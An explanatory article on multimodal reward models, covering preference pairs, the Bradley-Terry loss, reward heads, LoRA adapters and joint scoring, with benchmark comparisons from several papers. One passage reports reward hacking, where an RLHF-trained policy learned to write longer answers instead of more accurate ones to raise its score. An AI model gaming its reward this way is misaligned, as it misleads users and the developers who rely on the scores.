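# Reward models for multimodal AI: adapters, human preference data and accuracy tests

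## What is a multimodal reward model, and how does it learn from comparisons?

A multimodal reward model takes a prompt containing an image or a video, together with an answer, and outputs a score meant to reflect how much people would prefer that answer. It learns from comparisons in which people look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) pairs a photograph of a motorcycle parked at the side of a road, with nobody on it, with the question "What is the gender of the person riding the motorcycle in the image?" One model answered that the rider is a woman. Another answered that the picture shows only a parked motorcycle and does not give enough information to tell. Most people who can see the photograph will prefer the second answer. The photograph, the question, the two answers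 and that judgement form one preference pair.

The reward model scores the two answers separately. It takes the photograph, the question and the answer about the parked motorcycle, and outputs a number, say 1.2. It then takes the same photograph and question with the answer about the woman, and outputs another number, say 0.4. The ranking is correct because people prefer the answer with the higher score. *MSRL* (2026) applies the same definition to models that score generated images and videos, where the image or video is the answer and the text is the prompt.

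### The models involved and how they fit together

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder, so that it can answer in text about a picture. Sun and colleagues started from an open model called LLaVA. Its encoder is CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with their captions. CLIP turns the picture into a grid of vectors, each describing one patch. A projector, which in LLaVA is a single linear layer, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna, then processes the image vectors and the words of the question as one sequence and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

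Developers build a reward model from a pretrained vision-language model, called the backbone. They keep nearly all of it but replace the final layer, which predicts the next token, with a reward head, a small layer that turns the backbone's internal state into one number. Sun and colleagues take that state at the last token of the answer, by which point the network has processed everything before it. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) averages the state over all tokens instead.

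The model whose answers receive the scores is the policy. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where it means whatever chooses the next action, and here each action is the next token. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) connects policy and reward model in three stages:

- Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example conversations, so that it follows instructions.
- They sample pairs of answers from that model, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and train the reward model on the choices.
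- The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Most of the early work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this.

In the third stage, training maximizes the policy's average reward minus β times a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the model it started as. A larger β penalizes this movement more heavily. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

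The method came from work on text models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, applied these stages to GPT-3. A year later, Sun and colleagues described LLaVA-RLHF as, to their knowledge, the first successful adaptation of RLHF to multimodal models. They trained it with small adapters to save memory and told annotators to put truthfulness about the image before helpfulness. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), Li, Fan and colleagues described the standard reward model for vision-language models as one that gives a single score to an image, a prompt and a response together.

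### What the scores are for

Besides training a policy, developers can use a reward model to select answers and filter data. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. This requires generating N answers instead of one, but no further training of the policy. In data filtering, the reward model scores existing training examples, and developers discard those with low scores.

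Zang and colleagues tried all three with one reward model. Their starting policy scored 37.5 on WildVision, a test built from user-submitted prompts, and PPO training against the reward model raised that to 74.6. Choosing the best of four answers from the trained policy raised the score to 77.7, while the average answer grew only from 274 to 283 tokens. For filtering, they report that low scores were associated with faulty examples in image and video datasets, such as empty answers, invented content and questions that did not match the picture.

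The jump on WildVision should be read with caution because a judge model, not a person, grades that test, and Zang and colleagues found that such judges favour long answers. Part of the gain may also be closer agreement with GPT-4o's judgments, since GPT-4o supplied many of the preference labels that trained their reward model and they name it as the kind of judge these tests use. The training seems to have changed how the policy converses far more than its knowledge, because its scores barely moved on tests with fixed answers. It scored 79.4 before and 79.0 after on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 63.7 before and 63.4 after on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about pictures.

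### From a choice between two answers to a training loss

People supply choices, and the reward model has to output numbers. The link between them is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. Give each competitor a positive strength u. The probability that competitor 1 beats competitor 2 is then

P(1 beats 2) = u₁ / (u₁ + u₂)

A reward head can output any number, including a negative one, so the strength is written as u = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r₁ leaves

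P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 and turns zero into one half. Only the difference between the scores matters. That difference is also the logarithm of the odds: a lead of 0.8 means odds of e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1.

Training then looks for the weights under which the choices that people actually made are as probable as possible. The probability of a whole dataset is a product over its pairs, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. With the sign reversed, so that smaller is better, each pair contributes what *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, derives as the standard loss:

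loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

This is the Bradley-Terry loss. For a multimodal model, both scores depend on the image as well as the text. With the motorcycle scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the probability of the human choice is σ(0.8) = 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the reward model had swapped the scores, giving the higher one to the answer about the woman, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

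| Score of preferred answer | Score of other answer | Difference | Probability of the human choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 6.2 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

A reward model that cannot separate the answers has a loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, so a model whose loss stays near that value during training has not learned to tell them apart. The loss pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down by equal amounts, each proportional to one minus the probability in the table. That value is 0.31 for the correctly ordered motorcycle pair, 0.69 for the reversed one and 0.05 when the lead is 3. The pairs that the model still gets wrong therefore have the most influence on training.

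*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains when a person's choice between two answers follows the same formula as the result of a match. It assumes that every answer has a fixed true value, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to each value and picks the answer with the larger total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Under these assumptions, 0.69 means that 69 annotators in 100 would choose the answer about the parked motorcycle. A Gaussian distribution would give a slightly different curve, known as Thurstone's model, so the logistic is partly a choice of convenience.

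The analogy with sport is also weaker because each answer is compared so rarely. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of competing language models, had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. That is about 26,000 per model, which is ample for estimating each model's strength separately. An answer in a reward model's training set typically appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate its strength. The score therefore has to be computed from features that many answers share, namely the backbone's internal states. What the model learns from an answer that invents a rider in one photograph can then carry over to an answer that invents a dog in another. Sun, Shen and Ton prove, for text and under smoothness assumptions, that a neural network fitted in this way approaches the true preference probabilities as the number of comparisons grows.

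### Why scores from different prompts do not compare

Adding 5 to both motorcycle scores, as in the last row of the table, changes neither the probability nor the loss. The constant can also differ between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt, and they show that equivalent functions give the same preference probabilities. For a multimodal model, the prompt includes the picture. Suppose the reward model gives 3.0 to an answer about a photograph of an airport. Subtracting 2.5 from every score for that photograph would not change the loss on any pair, so the 3.0 is no evidence that the airport answer is better than the motorcycle answer that scored 1.2.

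The constant doesn't affect two of the three uses. Best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels out. For training with the penalised objective, Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same optimal policy. The constant can affect data filtering, which compares answers to different prompts.

Sources disagree about whether scores of this type can be used to filter data. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes them as absolute assessments of quality, suitable for thresholds and filters. Li and colleagues hold that a score of 0.8 has "no stable meaning across prompts, candidate pools or checkpoints". The first description is right in the sense that a developer can compute the score without a second answer to compare it with. But the Bradley-Terry loss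 doesn't fix a common zero point, which supports Li and colleagues. A single set of weights produces all the scores, which probably limits how much the zero point shifts between prompts, and the faulty examples that Zang and colleagues found at the low end suggest that very low scores do carry some information. But they also found that average scores differed between task domains, so one cut-off for a mixed dataset would remove more from some domains than from others, whether or not the examples there were worse. The one measured result shows a small gain from filtering. Sun and colleagues used the LLaVA-RLHF reward model to filter out 70, 50 and 30 percent of LLaVA's training data, and the retrained models scored between 81.2 and 81.8 on LLaVA-Bench, a test of conversation about images, compared with 81.0 for the original 7-billion-parameter model. Results on three other tests hardly changed.

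Developers recentre scores, but this does little to make them comparable across prompts. The InstructGPT team shifted all scores by one constant so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero, which leaves the differences between prompts unchanged. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in a pair, which pulls 1.2 and 0.4 towards 0.4 and −0.4. A pair of excellent answers and a pair of poor ones would both end up centred on zero, so the zero point is a convention that carries little information about quality. Comparing answers to different prompts could put the scores on a common scale. Sun, Shen and Ton see no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt, but most datasets are limited to such comparisons.

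### What the image adds

An answer about a picture can be fluent, polite and apparently helpful but still describe the picture falsely, which researchers call hallucination. The term first covered objects that a caption mentions but the image lacks. Sun and colleagues extend it to any description unfaithful to the image, including wrong attributes, relations and surroundings. Li and colleagues give an example in which changing one word in the caption "two brown horses beside a red fence" makes the fence blue. The two captions match in length and style, so a model that processed only the text would have no basis for ranking them. A multimodal reward model has to get the fence's colour from the image.

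Helpfulness and truth can also conflict within one answer. The LLaVA-RLHF paper includes a photograph with the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas", for which the reference answer is an airport in Houston. The model trained with RLHF named the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport. The paper presents this as the more helpful reply, and it may be, but it also includes details that the reference answer does not support. An annotator who likes detail and one who checks each claim against the picture could disagree about which answer is better.

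The reward model relies on its backbone's vision to catch such errors. If the backbone mistakes a parked motorcycle for one with a rider, the reward head inherits the mistake. Sun and colleagues found in early experiments that their reward model sometimes failed to detect the policy's hallucinations. Ordinary RLHF raised their 7-billion-parameter policy from 86.3 to 93.4 on LLaVA-Bench but left it at 1.8 on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions chosen to provoke hallucination, where higher is better. They attributed this to reward hacking, in which the policy had learned to write longer answers instead of more accurate ones. When they gave the reward model human-written captions of the image and added penalties for wrong answers and for length, the policy reached 94.1 on LLaVA-Bench and 2.1 on MMHal-Bench. The captions provided some of the information the reward model had missed in the image,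 but the result does not separate their effect from that of the penalties.

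## How do small adapters turn a vision-language model into a scorer?

A pretrained vision-language model can already describe a picture, so building a reward model mostly means adapting that ability to produce a score. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next token with a reward head, and they choose which internal state the head receives and which of the backbone's weights to train. As a compromise on the second choice, they can keep the backbone's own weights fixed and train a much smaller set of added weights, called adapters.

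### Replacing the word-prediction layer

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, often 30 or more. For every token, each layer produces a vector called a hidden state, which usually contains a few thousand numbers. To choose the next token, the model multiplies the last layer's hidden state by a large matrix, and this gives one value for each token in the vocabulary. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, that matrix contains 131 million weights. A reward model needs only one value, so the simplest reward head needs only 4,096 weights:

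r = w · h

Here h is the hidden state and w is the vector of weights. The head multiplies each number in h by the matching number in w and adds up the results. Some heads also add a constant, which has no effect on the Bradley-Terry loss. Li and colleagues leave it out.

Sun and colleagues used a linear head for LLaVA-RLHF and otherwise kept LLaVA's architecture as it was. Skywork-VL Reward and InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward, two reward models of about 7 billion parameters, also compute a single number from the final hidden state, as Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, describe them. Zhang and colleagues built BaseReward on Qwen2.5-VL and gave it a head with two layers:

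r = w₂ · SiLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

SiLU is an activation function, SiLU(x) = x·σ(x), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. In a linear head, each feature of the hidden state adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the others. A two-layer head can make the effect of one feature depend on another. For example, it could reward detail when the answer fits the photograph and penalize it when the answer does not.

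A two-layer head adds few weights to the model. Yang and colleagues put one on Molmo2-4B, whose hidden states have 2,560 numbers. The first layer reduces these to 1,024 and the second reduces those to one, which takes about 2.6 million weights. That is roughly a thousand times as many as a linear head has, but less than a tenth of a percent of the number in the backbone.

### Does the design of the head matter?

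Zhang and colleagues tested seven heads on the same 7-billion-parameter backbone with about 200,000 preference pairs. On VL-RewardBench, a test of preference pairs about images, the linear head ranked 71.2 percent of pairs correctly and the two-layer SiLU head ranked 76.5 percent correctly. Heads with three, four and five layers scored 71.4, 69.1 and 73.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a linear head gives the worst results, although the four-layer head did worse on this test.

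One of the seven heads had two linear layers with no activation function between them. Multiplying by two matrices in a row is the same as multiplying by one, so this head can only compute what a single linear layer computes. Yet it scored 0.5 points higher than the linear head on VL-RewardBench and 2.9 points higher on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. Differences of that size can therefore arise during training, so a gap of a point or two between heads is weak evidence that one design is better.

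Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Molmo2-4B with 73,000 training samples. Averaged over six tests, the SiLU head scored 64.8 and the linear head 64.0. They describe this as the same finding as BaseReward's. The order is the same, but the size of the gap is very different when both are measured on VL-RewardBench with equal weight for each category of question:

| Reward head | BaseReward experiments, VL-RewardBench | Molmo2-4B, VL-RewardBench | Molmo2-4B, average of six tests |
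|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 70.3 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Two layers, Tanh | 73.7 | 69.1 | 60.5 |
| Two layers, SiLU | 75.6 | 62.1 | 64.8 |

A SiLU head scored 5.3 points higher than a linear head in one set of experiments but only 0.1 higher in the other. The two sets used different backbones, data and training objectives, so it isn't clear which of these explains the disagreement. Tanh, an activation function that maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, gave Molmo2-4B its best result on VL-RewardBench but its worst average, so a developer who tested only on that benchmark would have picked the worst head overall. A two-layer SiLU head is a sensible default because it needs little compute and did best on average in both papers, but the gain may be small.

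Some heads take in more than one hidden state. In most language models, a token's hidden state can only draw on that token and the ones before it, so when the image comes before the text, the text cannot affect the image's vectors. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, add that information about the image becomes diluted in the deeper layers. Their reward model, LLaVA-Reward, scores generated images, and its head uses cross-attention to bring the image back in at the end. The head turns the final hidden state into a query and compares it with every image vector from the projector, taken before the language model processes it. It then averages the image vectors, giving closer matches more weight, and a linear layer converts the result into a score.

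Zhou and colleagues compared this head with a single-layer one on MJ-Bench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two images generated from the same prompt. Accuracy rose from 39.7 to 55.2 percent on safety and from 87.3 to 91.1 percent on fidelity, which concerns visual defects such as malformed objects. These figures count tied scores as errors, which explains much of the low safety result. Without ties, safety accuracy rose from 81.1 to 92.1 percent. On alignment, which concerns whether the image matches the prompt, accuracy fell from 68.2 to 66.1 percent. This is odd because the module was meant to improve reasoning about how text and image relate, yet it seems to have helped most where the image can be judged without the prompt.

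LLaVA-Reward can also output two numbers for each image instead of one. If the outputs for two images are (a, b) and (c, d), the model calculates the first image's lead as ad − bc, which changes sign when the images swap places. Unlike ordinary scores, this design can represent circular preferences. If the outputs for three images are vectors of length one, spaced 120 degrees apart, each image has a lead of 0.87 over the next, so the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. However, no image has a score of its own, so this version can't be used where one is needed. On alignment, the two-number version reached 66.1 percent and the ordinary version 65.2. Zhou and colleagues consider the ordinary Bradley-Terry version the more general choice.

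### Which token and which layer should the head use?

The model produces a hidden state for every token at every layer, so developers have to choose which hidden states to feed into the head. Most use the one for the last token of the answer, and the main alternative is to average over many tokens.

The evidence is inconsistent on whether the last token or an average over tokens works better. With Molmo2-4B, Yang and colleagues found almost no difference, with an average score of 64.8 for the last token and 64.6 for the mean. Combining the first and last tokens gave between 62.7 and 63.4. For LLaVA-Reward, averaging over all tokens reduced accuracy on alignment from 66.1 to 54.6 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. But in the one full training run where Li and colleagues compared the two, the mean over the answer's tokens beat the last token by 7.5 points.

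Part of the explanation may be that Li and colleagues kept the backbone frozen. Pretraining shaped the last token's hidden state to predict the next word, and freezing the backbone preserves that. When training can change the backbone, the network can learn to gather whatever the reward head needs at that position. The methods also average over different tokens, because Li and colleagues leave out those of the image and the prompt. That difference can't be the full explanation, since Zang and colleagues average over all tokens and still built a reward model that greatly improved their policy's score on WildVision. The choice of tokens needs testing for each build, under conditions that resemble the final training. Li and colleagues first ranked the options with brief training on stored hidden states, and in those trials the last token ranked first for three of their backbones.

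The choice of layer follows a clearer pattern, at least for frozen backbones. Li and colleagues trained linear heads on every layer of four Qwen3-VL models, and the best layer was never the last:

| Backbone | Number of layers | Best layer, counted down from the last |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36 | 6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 12 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64 | 12 |

The best layer for GLM-4.1V-9B, which has 40 layers and comes from another model family, was also 12 below the last. Accuracy is nearly flat for several layers around each of these points, so the exact choice matters less than avoiding the final layers. Those layers probably do worse because they specialize in choosing the next word and lose some of the information a linear head could use.

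The size of the benefit is less certain. With the 4-billion-parameter model, moving from the last layer to the chosen layer raised accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench from 69.6 to 72.4 percent, and from 57.5 to 63.3 percent on the five categories that Li and colleagues consider most informative. But they had used the same benchmark to choose the layer, which favours that layer in the comparison. On VL-RewardBench, which they had not used to choose the layer, the gain was 2.1 points. For GLM-4.1V-9B, the gain was 6.4 points on Multimodal RewardBench but only 0.4 on VL-RewardBench.

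The last layer may be good enough for scoring if training can change the backbone. Zhou and colleagues tried several layers for a version of LLaVA-Reward that classifies images as safe or unsafe. The last layer, layer 32, did better than layer 21, the best of the earlier layers they tried. Their backbone had an adapter, so training could adjust the final layers for scoring.

### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

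A reward head can only use what the hidden state contains. If the hidden states of good and bad answers differ too little, or in ways a small head cannot detect, developers have to change the layers that produce those states. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the language model. LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced for language models in 2021, keeps those weights fixed and trains a correction to them.

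Most of a language model's weights belong to matrices. A matrix W takes an incoming vector x and produces the vector Wx. LoRA replaces W with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where r is the rank and α is a scaling constant. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Then A has r rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and their product BA has the same shape as W. Training changes A and B and leaves W alone.

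The adapter computes its correction in two steps. Multiplying x by A produces r numbers, each of which measures how strongly one pattern is present in x. Multiplying those numbers by B produces a vector of 4,096 numbers, which is the sum of one direction per pattern, each scaled by that pattern's strength. An adapter of rank 1 can respond to one pattern and shift the output in one direction, while an adapter of rank 64 can respond to 64 patterns and shift the output in up to 64 independent directions. Developers usually start B at zero so that the adapted model behaves exactly like the original before training.

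At rank 64, A and B have 64 × 4,096 = 262,144 weights each, or 524,288 together. W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216, so the adapter trains about 3 percent as many weights as full fine-tuning would for this matrix. The adapter's size grows in proportion to its rank, so rank 128 doubles it to 1,048,576 weights, or about 6 percent.

The saving depends on the necessary change being simple enough to fit into r directions. This is plausible for a reward model because the backbone already has to represent whether a motorcycle has a rider in order to describe the photograph. The adapter only has to make a mismatch between the answer and the photograph easier for the reward head to detect. If the backbone lacks the information, the change may be much harder to make at any rank.

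The constant α controls the strength of the correction. Yang and colleagues set α to 16 and r to 64, so their model adds a quarter of BA to W. Training could make B four times as large to compensate, so this scaling doesn't limit what the adapter can express. But at the same learning rate, a smaller α/r makes each training step change W′ less. An adapter's α is therefore hard to interpret without its rank and learning rate.

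Developers also choose which matrices to adapt. Each layer of a language model has attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. Sun and colleagues adapted both. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama design that underlies the smaller version of Vicuna, each of the 32 layers has four attention matrices and three larger feed-forward ones. At rank 64, adapting only the attention matrices adds about 67 million weights, while adapting all seven adds about 160 million, or 2.4 percent of the model's original size.

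### Where the memory saving comes from

Training needs far more memory for a weight it updates than for one it keeps fixed. In a common configuration, a fixed weight takes two bytes. A trained weight takes about 16, because the computer also stores its gradient, a high-precision copy and two running averages for the optimizer. Full fine-tuning of 7 billion weights therefore needs about 112 gigabytes. With LoRA, the fixed backbone takes 14 gigabytes and the 160 million adapter weights take less than 3.

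These totals leave out the intermediate results that training stores for every token. LoRA saves much less memory on these because the training signal still has to travel back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters. Images and videos turn into many tokens, so storing their intermediate results takes considerable memory. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the average input to Molmo2-4B was 2,636 tokens for images and 12,539 for videos.

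Sun and colleagues had to fit more than the reward model in memory. PPO training uses four models at once: the policy, a copy of the original policy for the Kullback-Leibler penalty, the reward model, and a value model that estimates the eventual score of an unfinished answer. When they trained their 7-billion-parameter policy, the reward and value models had 13 billion parameters each. Separate copies of all four would contain 40 billion weights and take up 80 gigabytes before any training. Models that start from the same backbone can share one copy of it and differ only in their adapters, which here would halve the number of weights. Sun and colleagues used LoRA for all their RLHF training so that the four models would fit on one GPU.

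### Three reward models built with LoRA

The table compares LLaVA-RLHF's reward model with two later ones. The rank for LLaVA-Reward comes from the supplementary material to *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*.

| | LLaVA-RLHF reward model | LLaVA-Reward | Molmo2-4B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described by | Sun and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
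| What it scores | Text answers about images | Generated images | Text answers about images and video |
| Backbone | LLaVA with a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna | Phi-3.5-vision, 4.2 billion parameters | Molmo2-4B, 4 billion parameters |
| LoRA rank | 64 | 128 | 64 |
| Trained besides the adapter | Linear reward head | Projector and cross-attention head | Two-layer SiLU head |
| Where the head gets its input | Last token of the answer | End-of-text token and projected image vectors | Last token of each answer |
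| Training data | 10,000 human comparisons | 84,000 pairs for fidelity, 158,000 for alignment | 436,000 preference samples |

The ranks are similar, although the amount of training data differs by a factor of more than 40. None of the three papers reports comparing different ranks for its reward model, so the ranks in the table worked, but lower ones might have worked equally well.

Zhou and colleagues used LoRA partly so that one backbone could score several qualities, such as fidelity and safety. They trained a separate adapter for each quality, so a developer can switch between them by loading a different adapter while the backbone stays in memory. The trained parts added 8 percent to the parameter count, more than the LoRA rank alone would suggest, because they include the projector and the cross-attention head.

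The safety adapter also learned from a different type of label. Each of its 8,100 training images was labeled safe or unsafe instead of being compared with another image. The loss is −log σ(s) for a safe image with score s and −log(1 − σ(s)) for an unsafe one. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss gives a score of zero a fixed meaning, which is a predicted 50% chance that the image is safe. That makes the scores easier to use as a filter, but people must be able to label each image on its own.

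Unlike the other two models, the Molmo2-4B model processes several answers to the same prompt at once and gives each its own score. Yang and colleagues trained it for three epochs, or passes through the data, and kept the vision encoder frozen.

### How much of the backbone has to change?

The option that takes the least compute is to leave the vision-language model's own weights unchanged. Li and colleagues trained a linear head with 2,048 weights on a frozen 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Since a frozen backbone always produces the same hidden states for the same input, they could compute and store the states once, then train only the head. They estimate that this takes about a thousandth of the compute of full fine-tuning, not counting the passes through the backbone that both methods require. Testing 540 combinations of settings took about nine minutes on a GPU. Adapter training can't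 reuse stored hidden states, because every training step changes them.

To measure how much accuracy is lost by freezing the backbone, Li and colleagues trained two versions on the same 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset of answers about images with preferences supplied by an AI model. They trained only the head in one version, and the whole language model in the other, with the vision encoder still frozen. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each version ranked correctly.

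| Test | Frozen backbone | Language model fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V pairs kept out of training | 55.1 | 63.7 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, all released pairs | 57.7 | 68.6 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 54.4 | 61.3 |
| VL-RewardBench, without pairs that overlap with RLAIF-V | 67.2 | 72.7 |

Fine-tuning the language model gained 11 points on Multimodal RewardBench as a whole. The gain was 7 points on the five categories that remain after excluding visual question answering and a safety category whose results depended heavily on answer length in other experiments by Li and colleagues. With the backbone frozen, the head learned very little from the training pairs. It scored only 1.4 points above the 56.3 percent that the unmodified backbone had reached on the full benchmark when Li and colleagues ranked answers by the probability the model assigned them. More training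 would probably not have helped, since the frozen version went through the data about 14 times and the fine-tuned one about seven times. Each result comes from a single run, but a difference of 11 points on 4,711 pairs is too large to dismiss as chance.

Two other results limit this conclusion. With a frozen 4-billion-parameter backbone and 15,000 RLAIF-V pairs, a linear head reached 59.8 percent on the five categories, close to the fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model's 61.3 percent. A larger backbone may already contain, in usable form, what a smaller one has to learn. The type of comparison used in training also matters. When Li and colleagues trained the frozen 2-billion-parameter model on captions with deliberately introduced errors, it scored 68.2 percent on Multimodal RewardBench, about as well as the version they fine-tuned on RLAIF-V.

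LoRA lies between these extremes, and Zhou and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning. They trained LLaVA-Reward both ways on human judgments of image fidelity, with Phi-3.5-vision as the backbone and the vision encoder frozen. The LoRA version ranked 91.1 percent of MJ-Bench's fidelity pairs correctly, compared with 86.3 percent for the fully fine-tuned version, which took 15 hours (110 percent) longer to train.

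Full fine-tuning can make any change that LoRA can make and many others, so it would be surprising if it were always worse. It may have overfitted here, because a model whose weights can all change can learn peculiarities of its training images that don't help on new ones. The learning rate could also be responsible. Full fine-tuning usually needs a lower rate than LoRA. Li and colleagues used 0.00001 for full fine-tuning, while Zhou and colleagues trained their adapter at 0.0002. If Zhou and colleagues used the same rate for both methods, the comparison would favour LoRA. The experiment also covers only one backbone and one quality of generated images. It supports LoRA as a reasonable choice for reward models trained on tens of thousands of pairs, but it doesn't establish that LoRA would beat full fine-tuning at ranking text answers.

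Yang and colleagues trained adapters and heads for two backbones to score text answers, using 73,000 samples, and averaged the results over six tests. Molmo2-4B scored 59.7 when it judged answers in words without any reward training, and 64.8 with the adapter and head. Qwen3-VL-4B started higher, at 63.5, and gained less, reaching 65.1. Yang and colleagues didn't fine-tune the whole language model for comparison.

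All of these experiments kept the vision encoder frozen, even the ones that count as full fine-tuning, so they don't show whether training the encoder would help a reward model detect more in the picture. Zhou and colleagues report that the choice of backbone matters. When they replaced Phi-3.5-vision with Qwen2.5-VL and kept LoRA, accuracy on fidelity rose from 91.1 to 94.3 percent, which they attribute to a stronger vision encoder. Qwen2.5-VL is also about twice as large, but size alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because a LLaVA-NeXT backbone with 13.4 billion parameters scored only 90.8 percent.

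## Should answers be scored separately, together or in words?

A reward model that scores one answer at a time never compares answers directly. To rank the two answers about the motorcycle photograph, it runs twice, with only one answer in its input each time, but an annotator looks at both before choosing.

Two other designs let the model compare answers directly. A joint scalar model takes all the candidate answers in one sequence and outputs a number for each. A generative judge usually takes two answers at a time and writes its verdict in words, so it needs no reward head. In a hybrid design, the model writes a critique of an answer before a reward head scores it. The table shows what each design requires to rank four answers, as counted by Yang and colleagues.

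| Design | Input to one run | Output | Cost of ranking four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scalar model | Prompt and one answer | One number | 4 passes |
| Joint scalar model | Prompt and all four answers | Four numbers | 1 longer pass |
| Generative judge | Prompt and two answers | A verdict, often with reasons | 6 comparisons, each generating text |
| Critique, then score | Prompt and one answer | A critique and one number | 8 passes, plus the text of four critiques |

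A pass is one run of the network over a sequence, and generating text takes another step for each token. To rank four answers, the judge compares all six pairs, and the answer with the most wins ranks first. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, so the compute this method needs grows quickly with the number of answers.

### How joint scoring works

Yang and colleagues put the prompt x and the answers y₁ to y_N into one sequence:

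x, y₁, separator, y₂, separator, …, y_N

The separator is a special token added to the vocabulary. It always has the same ID, so a program can reliably find the boundaries between answers. The same reward head scores every answer, using the hidden state at that answer's last token, just before the next separator.

Each hidden state draws only on what comes before it, so an answer's score can depend on earlier answers but not on later ones. Suppose the first answer says the motorcycle is parked and the second is the one about the woman. By the end of the second answer, the network has processed two contradictory claims about the same photograph, and the second score can reflect that contradiction. A model that scores each answer separately could not detect it.

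Training uses a cross-entropy loss over the N scores:

loss = −log [e^r_best / (e^r₁ + … + e^r_N)]

The fraction is the probability the model gives to the answer people ranked first. If that answer scores 1.2 and three others score 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5, the probability is 0.51 and the loss is 0.68. Four equal scores would give a probability of 0.25 and a loss of 1.39.

With two answers, the fraction becomes

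e^r_preferred / (e^r_preferred + e^r_other) = σ(r_preferred − r_other)

This is the Bradley-Terry probability, so at N = 2 the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss. The two designs still differ, because the joint model's score for the second answer can depend on the first.

The cross-entropy loss ignores the order of the answers below the best one. Yang and colleagues also tried the Plackett-Luce loss, which treats the full ranking as a series of choices, first of the best answer, then of the best of those left, and so on. Plackett-Luce averaged 63.8 over six tests and cross-entropy averaged 64.8. Cross-entropy did 6.2 points better on VL-RewardBench but 3.2 points worse on VideoRewardBench, a test of answers about videos, so its higher average isn't enough to conclude that it is the better loss.

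### How much does joint scoring gain?

Yang and colleagues trained a joint and a separate version of the same reward model on 73,000 samples, with the same adapter settings, and then repeated this with a second backbone. The first four tests below measure pairwise accuracy. The last two, which Yang and colleagues built, measure how often the model picks the best of four answers, where guessing would score 25 percent.

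| Test | Molmo2-4B, joint | Molmo2-4B, separate | Qwen3-VL-4B, joint | Qwen3-VL-4B, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 62.1 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 73.8 | 61.9 | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 88.8 | 64.7 | 84.7 | 88.8 |
| VideoRewardBench | 64.3 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.1 |
| MR²Bench-Image, best of four | 52.5 | 41.2 | 58.8 | 49.6 |
| MR²Bench-Video, best of four | 47.1 | 37.6 | 47.5 | 40.6 |
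| Average | 64.8 | 54.0 | 65.1 | 63.0 |

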